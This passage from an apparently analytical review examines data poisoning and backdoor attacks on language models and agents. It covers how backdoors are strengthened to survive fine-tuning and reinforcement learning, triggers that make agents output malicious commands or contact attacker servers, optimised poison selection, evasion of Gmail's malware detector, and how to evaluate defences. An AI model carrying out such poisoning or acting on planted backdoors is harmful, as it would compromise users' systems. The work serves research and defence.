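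Zhan's team also prepared a backdoor to survive later training by strengthening it before releasing the model and adjusting the model so that clean fine-tuning would interfere with it less. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this backdoor succeeded 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. Someone who only posts text on the web cannot prepare a backdoor this way, because it requires control of the model. The attack might also be noticed, because the largest model's score on a standard test of software problems fell from 33.7% without a backdoor to 6.7% with the ordinary backdoor and 5.3% with the prepared one.

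Reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor if the planted behaviour earns a reward. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) taught models to send questions to a server that the attacker controls. The server returned correct answers, so models that used it scored better during training, and clean training therefore increased their use of it. After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server on at most 0.2% of questions. After reinforcement learning, they did so on 40% to 98% of questions like those in training and 13% to 30% of questions from other datasets.

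In a version with a trigger, the rate at which Qwen3-8B contacted the server on triggered questions rose from about 1% to 30%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the rate rose from near zero to 73%, though that model also contacted the server on about 7% of questions without the trigger.

This attack works only if the model has internet access during training and the attacker has good answers to the training questions. In the experiments, the server held the correct answer to every question in training and testing. A weaker version of the backdoor did not grow during the same reinforcement learning. Lai and colleagues expect training to leave behaviour unchanged if it has no effect on the reward and to suppress behaviour that lowers the reward. Under the right conditions, though, a developer who tests a model before reinforcement learning and finds nothing could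 still release it with an active backdoor.

Work on making models behave better also gives mixed evidence about how long the effects of pretraining last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining data. After identical post-training, the model misbehaved in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for a model without the extra text. But the harmful effect of adding text about misbehaving AI did not last, and after post-training that model also misbehaved less than the one without extra text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews work on training with such documents between pretraining and post-training. It cites one study in which the effects lasted through reinforcement learning and another in which they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason.

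### Triggers that appear without the attacker

An attacker who relies on a naturally occurring trigger doesn't need the second access that a classical backdoor requires. The idea predates language-model agents. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) calls such triggers *semantic* and gives two examples, a certain combination of words in a sentence and a car in a rare colour. It considers triggers made of added pixels inferior to an adversarial patch, a pattern that misleads an unmodified model.

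Hu's rare string has a similar weakness, since an attacker who can put text in front of an agent could try hiding instructions in that text instead. The ordinary string avoids this because the user's own request supplies the file path. The backdoor also works on paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After fine-tuning, the largest models produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% with paths from those documents, so they had learned to respond to the company's name in a path.

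With a natural trigger, the attacker gives up control over when the backdoor activates. A trigger common enough to appear in a victim's use may also appear in testing. If the trigger is an AI company's own name, its engineers are likely to activate the backdoor on their own computers, and with a single-attempt success rate of 50.9%, they would soon see the strange command. A rarer natural trigger lowers this risk, but the attacker may wait a long time for a victim.

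A backdoor with a natural trigger can also activate when the trigger is absent. Lai and colleagues tested nine phrases that are common in post-training data. Phrases typical of instructions for multiple-choice questions worked best, with the model contacting the server on 94–95% of questions with them and 0–18% of questions without them. When the trigger was a common medical phrase, the model contacted the server on 28–29% of questions without it, nearly as often as a model with no trigger (32%).

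The poison clearly causes the behaviour in Hu's experiments, but the company's name may not be the only thing that activates it. The prompts for the ordinary string are requests to set something up, often with a script, while those for the rare string are unrelated tasks such as checking files. The researchers excluded requests to download or install software from the rare-string tests because such requests might act as triggers themselves. They do not report how often the models trained on the ordinary string produced the command when a set-up request named a different company's path. The difference in prompts may also explain part of the ordinary string's large advantage over the rare one.

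### How far the agent experiment is from a real attack

The largest model that Hu and colleagues trained has 4 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. Hu and colleagues expect those models to be at least as vulnerable, because the attack's success rate rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. But they tested only three sizes within a sevenfold range, which is weak evidence for that forecast. Commercial post-training is also much longer than the study's, which used 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. Many developers also train on carefully chosen data between pretraining and post-training, and the effect of this stage on the poison is unknown.

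The poisoning rate is a bigger problem. In this experiment, 0.1% of the tokens amounts to about 500,000 documents. At the inclusion probability Graf's team estimated for comments on random web pages, an attacker would need nearly 400 million attempts to place that many. Hu and colleagues did not test placing the documents.

The attack became much weaker with less poison. In the largest model, 2,500 documents with the rare string produced the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07% of single attempts. With 250 documents, which was enough to plant gibberish in Souly's models, the command did not appear after post-training in any of five runs across the three model sizes. Each of these results comes from a single training run. For the ordinary string in the largest model, Hu and colleagues report only the two extremes, 500,000 documents and 250, so the study's highest success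 rate gives little indication of how many documents an attacker would need.

The test conditions were also artificial. All the file paths were invented, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both the poisoned documents and the test prompts, though on different topics, so real requests may resemble the poison less than the test prompts did. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if the command appeared in the agent's output, and did not run it on a victim's computer. An automated check rated 98.5% of a sample of the ordinary-string commands as likely to work if pasted into a command line. On a real system, the agent might need a person's approval before running a downloaded program, or might work in a closed environment that blocks unknown websites. Hu and colleagues recommend such safeguards because they work whatever the trigger is.

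## What practitioners and known incidents show

Researchers carried out almost all the attacks described so far, usually on models they had trained themselves. Evidence about whether anyone else uses such attacks comes from surveys of people who build machine-learning systems and from records of incidents. Surveys mostly show what companies fear and what an outsider could reach, while incident records show what attackers did, if somebody noticed and reported it.

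### What companies feared in 2020

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. They read out a list of attacks and asked which one would affect the organisation most. Poisoning came first with 10 votes, followed by model stealing with 6. Backdoors, a separate item on the list, received 4 votes and adversarial examples 2. (The published votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations.)

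The votes are weak evidence of how often these attacks happened. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of the subject, and one security analyst said it "looks futuristic" compared with phishing and ordinary malware. The researchers, who worked at Microsoft, suspected that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to post racist comments. A financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its choice. The sample also included ten cybersecurity organisations and no start-ups.

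### What an outsider can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who build AI systems, each of whom answered for one project. They asked whether third parties could access the training data and the model's parameters, inputs and outputs. They also asked how much of the training data came from public sources and how many queries an outsider could send.

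The researchers recruited participants between April and July 2023 through social media, personal contacts and online communities. Participation was anonymous and unpaid, and 70 people answered only some of the questions. About three quarters worked for companies with headquarters in North America or Europe. The researchers estimated the margin of error at around 6%, but that figure assumes a random sample, and the participants were volunteers.

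Most participants (71.6%) said that third parties could not reach their project's training data, and 6.6% said that anyone could. But an attacker can also tamper with data before a company collects it. Among projects whose final training data was closed to outsiders, 17.4% took more than half of it from public sources. Across the whole sample, 30.3% used no public data and 20.7% did not answer, leaving about half that may have used some.

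Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with 16 poisoning papers. The attacker altered 10–30% of the training data in 13 of the papers and more in the other three. Only about a tenth of participants took 10–30% of their data from public sources; most took much more or much less. The comparison is rough because no attacker controls every public source a company uses. Even a small public share may be unsafe, since Souly's team found that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor.

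A classical backdoor requires access to both the model's training data and its inputs, and only 4.7% of projects gave third parties both. That figure excludes backdoors already present in third-party models and triggers that occur naturally. Of the participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none. For many companies, a downloaded model may therefore be a more likely source of a backdoor than their own data.

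White-box evasion was possible in 4.1% of projects. The figure rose to 34.6% when the attacker did not need to know the model's parameters. About 16% of projects allowed fewer than 100 queries, about 16% set no limit, and only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Many published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only two of those that Grosse and colleagues compared worked with fewer than 100. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that published attacks claim success rates above 95% with under 1,000 queries but do worse on commercial cloud services, because common experimental mistakes inflate the published rates.

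An outsider could thus reach a model's inputs far more often than its training data. The difference is less clear if public sources count as outsider access. The comparison also applies better to ordinary business systems than to large language models, because more than half of the participants worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features, which is very different from a model that learns from much of the web. Participants who knew more about security did not give outsiders significantly less access, so exposure may be low more because of the nature of their businesses than because of caution.

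The published results cover opportunities for attack, while an earlier survey comes closer to measuring how often attacks occur. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems, and found reports of both evasion and poisoning. The reports came without technical evidence, and participants often confused attacks with accidental failures, so some of the reported poisoning may have been bad data that nobody had planted. Participants worried more about ordinary security problems than about either attack.

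In a newer survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. The survey adds little because 12 people are too few to update the earlier figures and the main finding concerned their attitudes.

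### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Practitioners often regard adversarial examples as an academic problem too. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) set out the case for this view in *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples in the research sense.

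They then obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate well-known websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of them looked different from anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that attackers had used for decades.

They also point to the defenses between an attacker and the model. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, and the early ones blocked attacks that need many attempts. Facebook used deep learning mostly in the last layer, which few events reached. The system also did not respond immediately, so a spammer might not have known which action had led to a block, or that a model was involved. Such an attacker gets little of the feedback that evasion research usually assumes.

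Apruzzese and colleagues also argue that researchers mismeasure the effort and expense of an attack. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal might well prefer the third-placed team's approach, because extra queries can be less of a burden than extra days of work. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

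The phishing evidence has a gap, because studying the pages a detector is uncertain about works well for finding crude evasion but poorly for finding skilled attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector that blocks pages with a high phishing score, lets through those with a low score and sends those in between to human analysts. A successful gradient attack would push the score low, so the page would never reach the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it, and they call for forensic methods that could settle the question.

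*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) poses a more direct challenge by testing how Gmail checks attachments. A quick scan looks for known malware. Magika, a small neural network, then helps identify the file type, and Gmail sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. Google had published Magika with its parameters, and Gmail used the same version, so an outsider could mount a white-box attack.

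The researchers used gradients to pick promising replacements for individual bytes of a malicious file, tried a batch of them, kept the best and repeated the process. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. With Gmail's permission, they also showed that such files could get through the whole system, because the wrong scanner examined them. Fooling Magika is easier for the attacker than disguising the malware from the right scanner. Google has since deployed a more robust version. A well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds against it only 20% of the time.

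The Gmail test shows that using gradients can be easier for a criminal than the alternatives, at least when a company publishes a component of its defences. It does not show that criminals do this, and Nasr and colleagues agree that very few known cases involve gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS (2026)* repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade a network intrusion detection system. But it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim, so it is not independent confirmation.

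### When is a robust model worth its cost?

Even if attacks do occur, a company may have better ways to stop them than retraining its model to be robust, meaning hard for an adversary to mislead. Raff, Benaroch and Farris make this argument in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, presented at a 2025 conference on AI, ethics and society. Robust models usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

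To weigh the trade-off, the three researchers compare the expected cost of errors for an ordinary model, on the left, with that for a robust one:

$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a\,p \;=\; c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

Here *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* is the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs *c<sub>n</sub>* and a successful attack costs *c<sub>a</sub>*. Every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on other inputs. Solving for *z* gives the largest loss of accuracy that a company should accept, before the cost of training:

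$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

In an example from Raff and colleagues, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and both kinds of error cost the same. The robust model is then worthwhile only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, their formula gives a minimum of about 86.3%. They acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, for example when a fraudulent borrower moves the money abroad. Their advice against robust models therefore depends on costs that each company has to estimate for itself. They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models end up in other companies' products.

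Raff and colleagues also rate how realistic attacks are for a typical company. They call black-box evasion realistic, white-box evasion impractical, and poisoning unrealistic or impractical. The Gmail test is a good reason to doubt that white-box evasion is impractical, since publishing a model gives everyone white-box access. Raff and colleagues themselves recommend robust models when attackers can take a product apart to study the model inside.

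The judgement on poisoning has weaker support. They cite the study of photo-altering tools by Radiya-Dixit's team as evidence that poisoning often fails, but face recognition favours the trainer in ways that spam and web text do not. They also looked for real cases and found no black-box poisoning, but they had excluded attacks that people carried out without automated tools. This rule suits their interest in automated attacks, but it removed Tay, their own example of an excluded attack and the best-known poisoning case, from the count.

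Their main protection against poisoning is to digitally sign every training example and its label, so that any later change can be detected. They note that an attacker could still poison the data before anyone signs it. They also suggest returning to data from before poisoning became a public threat, but this would not suit a language model that has to answer questions about recent events.

### Known incidents

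The table classifies the main cases by what the attacker changed. Evasion does not change the trained model, so the last column matters mainly for poisoning.

| Case | Kind of attack | Who carried it out | Effect on a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, Microsoft's chatbot | data poisoning through conversations | ordinary users | visible change in behaviour, no controlled comparison |
| Campaigns in 2026 to spoil AI training data | attempted data poisoning | protesters | none shown |
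| Phishing pages that passed a commercial detector | evasion | criminals | none |
| Invoice fraud against a Chinese tax office | evasion with faked faces | criminals | none |
| Proofpoint's spam filter | evasion using a copy of the model | outsiders who disclosed it | none |
| Cylance's antivirus product | evasion | outsiders who disclosed it | none |
| Gmail's malware detection | evasion using gradients | researchers with permission | none |
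| Malware in model repositories | malicious code, not data poisoning | attackers who upload files | none from the code itself |

Tay is the clearest case of poisoning outside a laboratory. According to Kakkad and colleagues, the chatbot retrained itself on the messages it received. Its users needed no special access and, unlike someone who poisons pretraining data, could see the results at once. The attack used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. We cannot tell from the racist posts alone how far the stored model had changed, because a chatbot can repeat an insult it has just read without having learned anything. Raff and colleagues think that a person reviewing new data and model updates would have greatly reduced the risk.

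The campaigns of 2026 target much larger systems. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described an online movement that wants to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. This aim is not evidence that any model got worse. The protesters also want to degrade models' overall performance, which gets harder as the amount of clean data grows.

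Criminals carried out the confirmed evasion attacks on phishing detection. Draganovic and colleagues received hundreds of screenshots from late 2022 of pages that a commercial detector had failed to block and human analysts had then confirmed as phishing. Most pages were so badly made that a person would probably have been suspicious. But in a test with 126 people who did not know the study was about phishing, some of the better pages fooled nearly everyone, including IT experts. Crude evasion of the model was therefore enough when the page also deceived people well.

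The Chinese fraud is the costliest case here, with $77 million stolen. The criminals stole photographs, used deepfakes to make the faces appear to respond to a camera, and sent the tax office invoices under the stolen identities. Raff and colleagues class this as black-box evasion, which fits the broad definition of an attack on a finished model's input. However, it has little in common with a small, calculated change to a picture, and an in-person check could have stopped it.

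Outsiders found the weaknesses in Proofpoint's and Cylance's products and disclosed them to the companies. Information that Proofpoint's product added to emails let outsiders build a copy of its spam model, attack the copy and transfer the attack to the original. This attack manipulated the spam filter at test time, unlike the poisoning of SpamBayes by Nelson's team. In Cylance's case, outsiders worked out which pieces of text the product treated as signs of a harmless program and inserted them into malware. Raff and colleagues recognise this as a trick already known in 2005 from attacks on spam filters. Neither disclosure proves that criminals had used the same method.

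Malware in model repositories is ordinary malicious code hidden in a model's files, so it does not depend on what the model has learned. Such cases show that attackers see shared models as a way into other people's computers, but they are not evidence that attackers can plant a behaviour through training.

### What the lack of poisoning cases shows

Recorded incidents include far more evasion than poisoning, and no confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a commercial model through its training data. But the records are limited. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems (2026)*, the AI Incident Database covered 1,366 distinct incidents in March 2026, but these include accidents and misuse of every kind. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al.) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones and counted 32 security incidents. It found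 that published accounts leave out crucial facts about the company and its AI system.

How much the silence means depends on how likely a successful attack is to become known. Suppose attackers have poisoned *k* systems and each case becomes public with probability *d*, independently of the others. The chance of hearing about none of them is

$$P(\text{no case becomes known}) = (1-d)^k$$

If *d* were 5%, the probability of silence would be 86% after three successful attacks and 8% after 50. If *d* were 0.1%, it would still be 95% after 50. These values of *d* are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real one.

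The chance that a backdoor attack becomes publicly known is probably low. A phishing page that gets past a detector stays on the web, where analysts can examine it, and its victims complain. A dormant backdoor leaves no comparable evidence, and when the trigger does appear, the model's owner may mistake the result for an ordinary error. A company that finds poisoned data may prefer not to disclose it. Carlini's team found no sign of past attacks in two image datasets, but could have missed a small one.

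The lack of reported poisoning attacks is better evidence about what attackers want. Criminals who get past detectors with decades-old tricks have little reason to spend months on poisoning, with no feedback and no certainty that anyone will train on their data. Raff and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, where attackers concentrate on ransomware because it pays better than fooling a model. If poisoning were easy money, many groups would probably be trying it, and some would be careless enough to get caught.

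This reasoning applies less well to a government or a saboteur who can wait for years and values secrecy more than quick profit. It is also based on attackers' choices under past conditions. A backdoor in an agent that can run commands is worth more to a criminal than one in an image classifier. Raff and colleagues also expect that if a company improves only its ordinary security, attacking its model will eventually take less effort than other attacks.

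## What a realistic evaluation of poisoning requires

Estimates of the danger from poisoning rest mainly on experiments, since nobody has confirmed a case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a commercial model through its training data. To be realistic, an experiment has to make assumptions that match a particular attacker and a particular system, even if it uses a large model or a small dose of poison. For example, an experiment that puts 50 poisoned examples straight into a fine-tuning set matches well the position of a contractor who writes 50 of the examples a company uses for fine-tuning. It provides little evidence about a stranger who posts comments on websites in the hope that the company's next model will learn from them, because the stranger cannot know whether the company will collect any of the comments.

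An experiment exaggerates the danger if its attacker is stronger than the real one, and a reassuring result may be false if its attacker is weaker. One experiment can contain both errors. Hu and colleagues gave the attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data, about half a million documents, which is far more than most outsiders could place. But they did not search for the most effective documents, which an attacker could do by testing candidates on a small model.

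Whether it is worse to assume too strong or too weak an attacker depends on the purpose of the test. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) gave their attacker the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure. They concede that a real attacker may not have all this, but argue that a defender should be able to withstand one who does. This justifies assuming a strong attacker when testing a defence, but the results are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary spammer succeeds.

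### Poison chosen at random

Most experiments pick the poisoned examples at random from a pool of candidates. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice matters. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to learn one of three backdoors, using the same clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples each time. Depending on which examples they chose, the success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

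An attacker cannot try every combination, because there are about 10<sup>21</sup> ways to choose nine examples from 900. The researchers' method, SAILS, starts by fine-tuning the model on 500 random sets and measuring how well each one works. The researchers then train a small language model to predict how well a set will work from its text. They use it to score half a million new sets and fine-tune on ten of them, mostly the highest-scoring. They add the results to the small model's training data and repeat. The table gives success rates in per cent for two to five poisoned examples among 100 or 200 clean ones.

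| Backdoor | Average random set | Best of 1,500 random sets | SAILS, 1,500 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | 4 | 39 | 72 |
| Output a command that deletes files | 39 | 76 | 92 |
| Agree to harmful requests | 28 | 52 | 67 |

Picking the individually strongest examples works much less well than building up a set one example at a time, because the examples interact. For the refusal backdoor, four copies of the best single example had no effect. A set that the researchers built up one by one succeeded 0% of the time with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four.

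A test with random poison therefore measures the risk from an attacker who makes no effort to choose which examples to use. But SAILS assumes an unusually well-placed attacker, who can fine-tune the victim's model hundreds of times on the victim's own clean data. At about three minutes per trial, 1,500 trials take 75 hours, and Muhamed and colleagues estimate that computing on this scale costs $75 to $150. The contractor could perhaps do this with a copy of an open model, but the stranger could not do it for a model that a company has yet to pretrain. The study did not cover pretraining or test whether a defence would catch the chosen examples.

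The attacker may not need the exact model. The sets of poisoned examples chosen on Llama beat random sets on six of nine other models for two of the backdoors, and on four of nine for the file-deleting command. The method also worked on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters, through a fine-tuning service that hid the model's internals. After 200 trials, the chosen pair of poisoned examples among 200 clean ones succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 16% for an average random pair. An evaluation should therefore state how many trials the attacker ran and on which model.

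### Describing the attacker and the poison

Readers can compare two results only if they know what each attacker knew and had access to. Souly and colleagues assumed an attacker who can rewrite a fixed number of training examples however they like. Hu's attacker adds documents that end up at random positions, and Koh's attacker has seen all the clean data. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a common framework of four specifications and six metrics for describing such attacks, because the existing terms come from work on classifiers and do not fully suit models that generate text.

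An evaluation needs to report the number of poisoned examples, their share of the training data and their length. Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Hu's averaged about 200 (2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens). A short web comment has about 50 tokens. So 250 documents could contain 420,000 tokens if they were as long as Souly's, or 12,500 if they were short comments.

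Researchers also have to measure inclusion separately for each kind of content, because filters may treat one kind of poison quite differently from another. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced the output of three tools that opponents of AI run on the web. Poison Fountain feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate errors, and the other two are "tarpits", which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed the filters of StarCoder2, an open project for training code models, close to the 95.0% for genuine code. Adding a full stop to the end of each paragraph of the tarpits' text raised the share that survived filtering from 16.4% to 91.9%.

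In the tests by Graf and colleagues, only 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters. The figure for code differs by a factor of 17, so neither figure can be used to estimate the other. A crawler also has to save a page before it can be filtered. Zhang's team found 564 documents from three of the tools' published addresses in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a dataset that developers use for pretraining. This is direct evidence that such material gets through, but one page would hardly change a model.

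The description should also include the computing, accounts and, above all, working time that an attack requires. Without this information, an attack that takes an afternoon looks as likely as one that takes a team several months. Similarly, it should state how long a defence takes to run and how much the defence reduces accuracy.

### Training the victim

An unusual training method can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it is. The image attacks that Schwarzschild's team reproduced often lost most of their strength under ordinary training. Muhamed and colleagues found the opposite. Their main tests used full-batch training, which computes every adjustment from the whole dataset, because it makes results reproducible, but developers normally use small batches. When the researchers doubled the amount of clean data, the chosen poisons stopped working entirely under full-batch training,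 while success with small batches reached 71% in some runs.

Testing only the pretrained model can also overstate or understate an attack, because later training stages can weaken or strengthen it. In Graf's largest model, the lowest dose of poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 11.2 percentage points after pretraining, but by only 2.3 after instruction tuning. Hu's backdoor with the ordinary string became much stronger after fine-tuning.

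These later stages take much less compute than pretraining. Hu's team pretrained their largest model on 16 processors for four and a half days, or about 1,700 processor-hours, while all three post-training stages together took about 100. Researchers who have pretrained a poisoned model therefore have little reason to skip post-training, although a company's own post-training would take longer.

A realistic test of poisoning should include models and targets that the researchers did not use to design the poison. Otherwise the success rate may show only that the poison works on one network or one photograph. If the attacker has the exact target, as a malware author does, testing on that target is fair.

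### Measuring the effect

A backdoor test needs four success rates, from a poisoned model and a clean one, each with and without the trigger. The effect of the poison on the trigger is

$$\text{effect} = (s_{P,T} - s_{P,0}) - (s_{C,T} - s_{C,0})$$

where *P* and *C* stand for the poisoned and clean models, and *T* and 0 for inputs with and without the trigger. Suppose the four rates are 85%, 10%, 40% and 10%. The poison then accounts for 45 percentage points, not 85, because the trigger already misleads a clean model, as optimised triggers can. If the attack has no trigger, the comparison between the poisoned and the clean model is enough.

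A realistic evaluation needs more than one training run, as Hu's experiments with smaller doses show. When 0.01% of the data was poisoned, the agent produced the command at least once on 0.8% of prompts. When 0.0005% was poisoned, it did so on 1.4%. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate at the lower dose to chance, since each result came from a single run.

Failures need even more repetition than successes. If each training run has a chance *p* of producing a working backdoor, the chance that *r* runs all fail is

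$$P(\text{no success in } r \text{ runs}) = (1-p)^r$$

An attack that works in 63% of training runs would still fail three times in a row about 5% of the time. Three failures cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, an attack that works in more than half of all runs. To rule out one that works in 10% of runs, researchers would need 29 failures in a row. Training a large model that many times is too expensive, so a failed attack on a large model is weak evidence of safety.

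Evaluations should report the success rate per attempt. In Hu's experiment, counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts worked raised the rate from 50.9% to 92.7%. Evaluations should also report how often the backdoor activates without its trigger. Otherwise an attack may seem well hidden even though its victim would soon notice it. Souly's team tested for this with phrases that resembled the trigger, which is a stricter test than ordinary text.

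Even a low rate of false activation matters if the trigger is rare. In Hu's largest model, the rare string produced the command in 1.8% of attempts. On otherwise similar tasks without the string, no model's rate exceeded 0.06%. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 such tasks and the string appears in 100 of them. The string would trigger the command about twice, but there could be up to 60 false activations, any of which might reveal the attack. The true number may be much lower, since the poisoned models never produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests. Muhamed and colleagues report false activation below 5% in all their settings. If a backdoor makes a model refuse harmless requests, a false activation rate near 5% would be easy to notice.

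### What 183 papers on defences tested

Evaluations of defences often leave out several of these things. *SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025.

They found that 73% of the papers tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million images in 1,000 classes. In their conclusion they write that 73% tested *only* on the two small datasets, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that most papers used three. The two most common attacks date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Most were dirty-label attacks with visible triggers, so the tests provide little evidence about an attacker who has to get past people checking the labels. Only nine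 papers measured how noticeable the attack was, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against an *adaptive attacker*, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. But by their own count, 58% of the papers considered such an attacker, so the problem is less extreme than the introduction suggests. The count doesn't measure how strong the adaptive attacks were.

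The researchers then ran more than 3,000 of their own experiments with 16 defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets. They poisoned between 0.5% and 20% of the data, and also ran the defences with no attack. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing.

No defence did well on every dataset. PDB kept accuracy at about 99% and attack success below 10% on MNIST, but failed completely on ImageNet-1K. Metasift was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K, where it kept accuracy between 66% and 80% and cut attack success to 1% or less. On CIFAR-100, however, it reduced average accuracy to about 13% even without poisoned data. A company that relied on tests from only one of these datasets could easily choose the wrong defence.

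Metasift's good result also does not cover clean-label poisoning. The clean-label attack Narcissus can poison only the images in one class, and ImageNet-1K has so many classes that poisoning all of one class falls short of the poisoning rates in the other tests. On CIFAR-100, the defences that suppressed Narcissus best left the model with single-digit accuracy. BadNets, an older and simpler attack, still succeeded 93.8% of the time against one defence on CIFAR-100, so defences need to be tested against simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

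These results probably understate what some defences can do, because each defence ran with its default settings on every dataset. A company would tune the settings, though without knowing which attack to tune them for. The attack's success rate also varied widely by chance for more than half of the defences over ten repetitions of one experiment.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and larger comparison, supports the same conclusion. It reports 122,236 experiments on 16 methods for removing a backdoor from a trained image model. Most of the newer methods were not substantially better than two of the earliest. Researchers would probably have noticed this sooner if each new paper had tested against the same varied set of attacks.

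### Attackers who know the defence

Research on adversarial examples showed earlier why a defence should be tested against attacks designed to defeat it. Inventors tested their defences against existing attacks, and the defences stopped them. Other researchers then designed attacks for particular defences, and many of those defences failed, including 18 whose weaknesses later studies exposed.

In terms of the poisoning formula, an adaptive attacker adds the defence to the limits on the poison:

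$$\max_{P \,\in\, \Delta \cap F} \; A(\theta^{*}(P))$$

Here *F* contains the sets of poisoned examples that the defence would let through. Koh and colleagues attacked five filters that remove unusual examples before training, and used this type of limit for most of them. The poison affects the limit, because a filter calculates what is normal from data that includes the poison.

One of the five filters discards any example that is far from its nearest neighbours. The attacker gets past it by placing many poisoned examples in almost the same spot, so that each has close neighbours. Another filter discards examples that are far from the average of their class. That average moves little when only 3% of the data is poison, so the attacker can look for the most harmful examples within the permitted distance.

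All the older attacks tested failed against the filters. With 3% poison, the new ones raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%. Anyone who had tested only the older attacks would have concluded that the filters worked. The models attacked were simple linear classifiers and the goal was to reduce overall accuracy, so the figures do not apply to backdoors in language models.

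Unlike an attacker who uses adversarial examples, a poisoner often has to commit to an attack before the developer chooses a filter, so assuming that the poisoner knows the filter may make the attacker too strong. The assumption is right for defences in published papers, for open data pipelines and for systems that retrain often enough for the attacker to learn from failures. For a company's secret filter, a fair evaluation would report results for both an attacker who knows the filter and one who has to guess.

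### Why headline numbers do not combine

The best-known figures on poisoning language models come from separate studies, and it is tempting to put them together. Take an inclusion probability of 0.1%, slightly below Graf's estimate for web comments, and Souly's average of 1,680 tokens per document. To place 250 documents, an attacker then needs

$$\frac{250}{0.001} = 250{,}000 \text{ attempts}$$

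Hu's agents needed far more poison for their high success rates. Their dose was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens:

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000}{1{,}680} \approx 60{,}000 \text{ documents}, \qquad \frac{60{,}000}{0.001} = 60 \text{ million attempts}$$

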